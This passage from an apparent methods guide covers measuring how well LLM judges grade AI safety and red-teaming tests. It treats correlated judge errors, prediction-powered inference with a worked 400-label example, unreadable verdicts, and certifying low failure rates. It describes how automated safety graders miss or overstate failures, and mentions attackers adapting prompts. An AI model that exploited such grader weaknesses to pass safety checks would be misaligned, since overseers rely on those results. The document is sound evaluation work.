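A further test used records of AI agents at work. The software edited 16 records to contain a violation and another 16 to comply with the rules. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 of the violations and accepted 15 of the acceptable records. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 14 and accepted 12. Both were right in 26 of 32 cases (81%), but Claude would understate the failure rate and Gemini would overstate it. Human review of the edits mattered here too, because reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records meant to contain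 violations.

A meaning judge should pass a test with identical texts, the simplest case of a harmless edit, but passing shows only that it doesn't report differences where there are none. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave judges two identical answers and checked whether they preferred one. Under strict instructions, Qwen2.5-32B called all 102 pairs ties, yet when the answers differed, it chose the better one only 59% of the time.

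For step 5, testers can score the same labelled cases with a word count, a classifier that uses only surface features, and a rule that accepts everything. Each has matched or beaten a real judge in at least one of the radiology or red-teaming studies. The judge's lead over the best of these baselines is a better sign of its worth than its accuracy.

### A second judge with different mistakes

Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Yang and colleagues asked the same model several times and took a majority vote. The correlation between the errors was 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Predictions that treated the votes as independent were typically wrong by 8–9 percentage points, while predictions that used the measured correlation were wrong by less than one. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have with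 independent errors.

The second judge in step 6 should therefore come from another model family, and testers should measure how often it makes the same mistakes as the first. They must also keep it out of the optimisation. If an attacker uses one judge to choose prompts, the final rate should come from the other judge or from people.

The same separation applies to the judge's prompt. If testers revise the prompt until the judge agrees with 200 labelled cases, they have fitted the prompt to those cases and need new ones to measure the judge's accuracy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failing to separate tuning data from final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes when trying to get the best performance out of a model.

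### A worked correction with 400 labels

A method called prediction-powered inference combines a small number of human labels with many automated verdicts. Suppose a red-team test produces 5,400 answers. People label 400 of them, chosen at random, and find 20 failures, or 5%. The judge flags 76 of the 400, including 19 of the 20 failures (a TPR of 0.95) and 57 of the 380 other answers (an FPR of 0.15). It also flags 900 of the remaining 5,000 answers, or 18%.

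Fiedler gives the formula for a refined version called PPI++. With *h* for the human failure rate in the sample, *q* for the judge's rate in the sample and *Q* for its rate on the other answers:

*corrected rate = h + λ × (Q − q)*

The judge flagged 19% of the sample but 18% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too many failures. The weight *λ* determines how much of this difference to use. For yes-or-no verdicts, the value that gives the narrowest interval is approximately:

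*λ = h(1 − h) × (TPR − FPR) ÷ [q(1 − q)]*

Here it is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.80 ÷ (0.19 × 0.81), or 0.25. The corrected rate is 5% + 0.25 × (18% − 19%), or 4.75%.

Two sources of chance variation determine the interval, the 400 labelled answers and the 5,000 unlabelled ones. Within the sample, the variance of the human label minus *λ* times the judge's verdict is 0.0381. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the rest is 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.148. The standard error is then:

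*√(0.0381 ÷ 400 + 0.25² × 0.148 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0099*

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.9 percentage points. The table compares this result with other ways of using the same data.

| Method | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts on the 5,000 answers | 18.0% | 16.9–19.1% |
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 2.9–7.1% |
| Formula based on the judge's error rates | 3.8% | 0–8.4% |
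| Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 1 | 4.0% | 0.4–7.6% |
| PPI++ with *λ* = 0.25 | 4.75% | 2.8–6.7% |

The raw verdicts have the narrowest interval and the worst estimate, because a large number of verdicts reduces only chance variation.

The best correction gives an estimate only slightly more precise than one from the human labels alone. Adding the judge helps about as much as adding 90 labels would. Failures are rare here and most flags are false, so a flag is only weak evidence of a failure. If the judge's false positive rate were 1% instead of 15%, the margin would shrink to about 1.1 points, and adding the judge would help about as much as adding 1,000 labels.

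Two of the corrections can do worse than ignoring the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives when the error-rate formula works better than using the same labels directly on the test. Its condition implies that, at a failure rate of 5%, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and non-failures must be about 96% accurate. The paper tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough. PPI++ avoids this problem in large samples because *λ* shrinks towards zero when the judge is uninformative.

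However, PPI++ needs the labelled answers to be a random sample from the test itself. If they come from an easier test with a different failure rate, the correction is biased. The error-rate formula still works when the failure rate differs, but only if the judge's true and false positive rates stay the same. When many of the answers are to rewordings of the same question, testers also have to calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole questions, because similar answers give less information than independent ones.

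Larger studies may need to allow for several influences on a judge's scores at once, such as the subject of a question and the length of the answer. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes statistical models that researchers can use to answer a study's main question and estimate the judge's biases at the same time.

### Publishing the whole judge

Usami and colleagues define a judge by its model version, input template, instructions and output settings, along with the program that extracts the verdict and the system that runs the model. If any of these changes, they treat the result as a new judge, even if the model's name stays the same.

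The extraction program can alter results substantially. Zhu's judge gave 30 answers that the program could not read. With five points needed to pass, the judge made the right pass-or-fail decision in 93% of the readable cases, but in only 80% of all cases if the unreadable ones count as errors.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But whenever the program could not read a verdict in the first round, it recorded a vote for answer A. Nobody logged how often this happened, so the gain may come partly from replacing these default votes. Testers should publish the number of unreadable outputs and the rule for handling them, and keep the raw text.

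A newer model isn't automatically a better judge either. Accuracy on a set of deliberately misleading pairs rose from 46% to 62% between the smallest Qwen3 model that Yang and colleagues tested and the next size up. But none of the nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases, across three datasets, showed a statistically clear change.

### Do expert labels cost too much?

People can't label every answer in a large test, but they only need to label a sample. If each case takes five minutes, two people who each label all 400 cases in the example will spend about 67 hours in total. That is a real expense for a small team, but a modest one for a developer whose safety claim depends on the result.

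Automated graders are much cheaper than human graders, and sometimes good enough for a first screening. RAND reports graders with average errors of 9–25 percentage points. Its best grader did about as well as non-experts in a small pilot and cost several orders of magnitude less. Matching non-experts is little reassurance when a grader must judge whether a medical answer would harm a patient.

Testers can also reduce the amount of labelling they need. If the judge changes, they can run the new one on answers that people have already labelled, but if the model under test changes, they need new labels for its answers. Simple rules can replace the judge for some checks, such as whether a number in a prompt has changed. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) likewise concludes that judges need human calibration and that cheaper, simpler methods exist in some situations.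 A team without any labels can still use a judge to find answers worth reading, but it shouldn't publish the share it flags as a failure rate.

### If experts disagree, is there anything to validate against?

Expert disagreement limits what a test of a judge can show, but it rarely affects every case. The radiologists who labelled CT reports agreed much more closely on the number of errors than on which errors were significant. A judge can therefore be tested on whether it finds a changed fact, even when experts disagree about how much the change matters.

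Labellers sometimes disagree because the instructions are vague. To reduce this, they can discuss practice cases, improve the written rule and then label new cases independently. Some disagreement will remain because more than one reading is defensible. A majority vote would hide that disagreement, so testers should keep each person's labels and calculate the result separately for each set.

Suppose one expert finds 20 failures among the 400 answers and another finds 32, which gives rates of 5% and 8%. Both rates rule out the judge's raw 18%, even though the experts disagree. But the claim that the model fails less than 6% of the time holds only for the first expert's estimate, so the testers can't make it without defending that expert's definition of failure.

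### Ranking, tracking and certifying

A judge can rank systems correctly even if it overestimates every system's rate, provided that its error rates are the same for each system. Testers need labelled answers from each system to check this. Fiedler recommends reporting the true positive rate minus the false positive rate for each system, along with the difference in this value between systems and an interval for that difference.

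A judge can bias a comparison even when the interval for the difference in its grading quality between two systems includes zero, so such an interval isn't enough to pass it. On mathematics questions, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were practically tied, and neither judge showed a statistically clear difference in how well it graded the two models' answers. Yet the raw verdicts put Gemma behind by 4–5 points, with intervals that excluded a tie. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put the gap at one point or less. PPI++ did less well on biology, where one judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers. It estimated Gemma's lead there at 15 points, with an interval of 6 to 24, when the true lead was 5. If a judge is that poor on one system's answers, testers should compare the systems using human labels alone.

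Testers can use a biased judge to track one product over time if the bias stays constant. They should keep the judge and the test fixed, save all answers, and label a new sample of answers at each release. New labels are needed because the judge's error rates could change if a release writes longer or more cautious answers, even if it is no safer. If the provider withdraws the judge's model, testers can rescore the saved answers with its replacement, so that the same judge scores every release.

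Certifying a low failure rate is the most demanding use of a judge, because a few missed failures can make the claim false. Good rankings and high kappas don't help much here, so people have to read a random sample of the answers the judge passed and count the failures.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 answers, and testers confirm that 30 of them are failures. The testers then read 299 of the 9,900 unflagged answers and find no failures. They can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the unflagged answers, or about 99, are failures. Including the 30 confirmed failures, they can say only that the overall failure rate is at most about 1.3%, although the failures they found make up just 0.3% of all answers. To lower the limit for unflagged answers to 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 of them without finding a failure.

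Even then, the limit covers only the attacks in the test. If attackers can adapt their prompts to the model, testers have to run the same kind of search on a sample of requests. They then have to certify a limit on the share of requests for which the search eventually succeeds, instead of the share of single answers that are unsafe.
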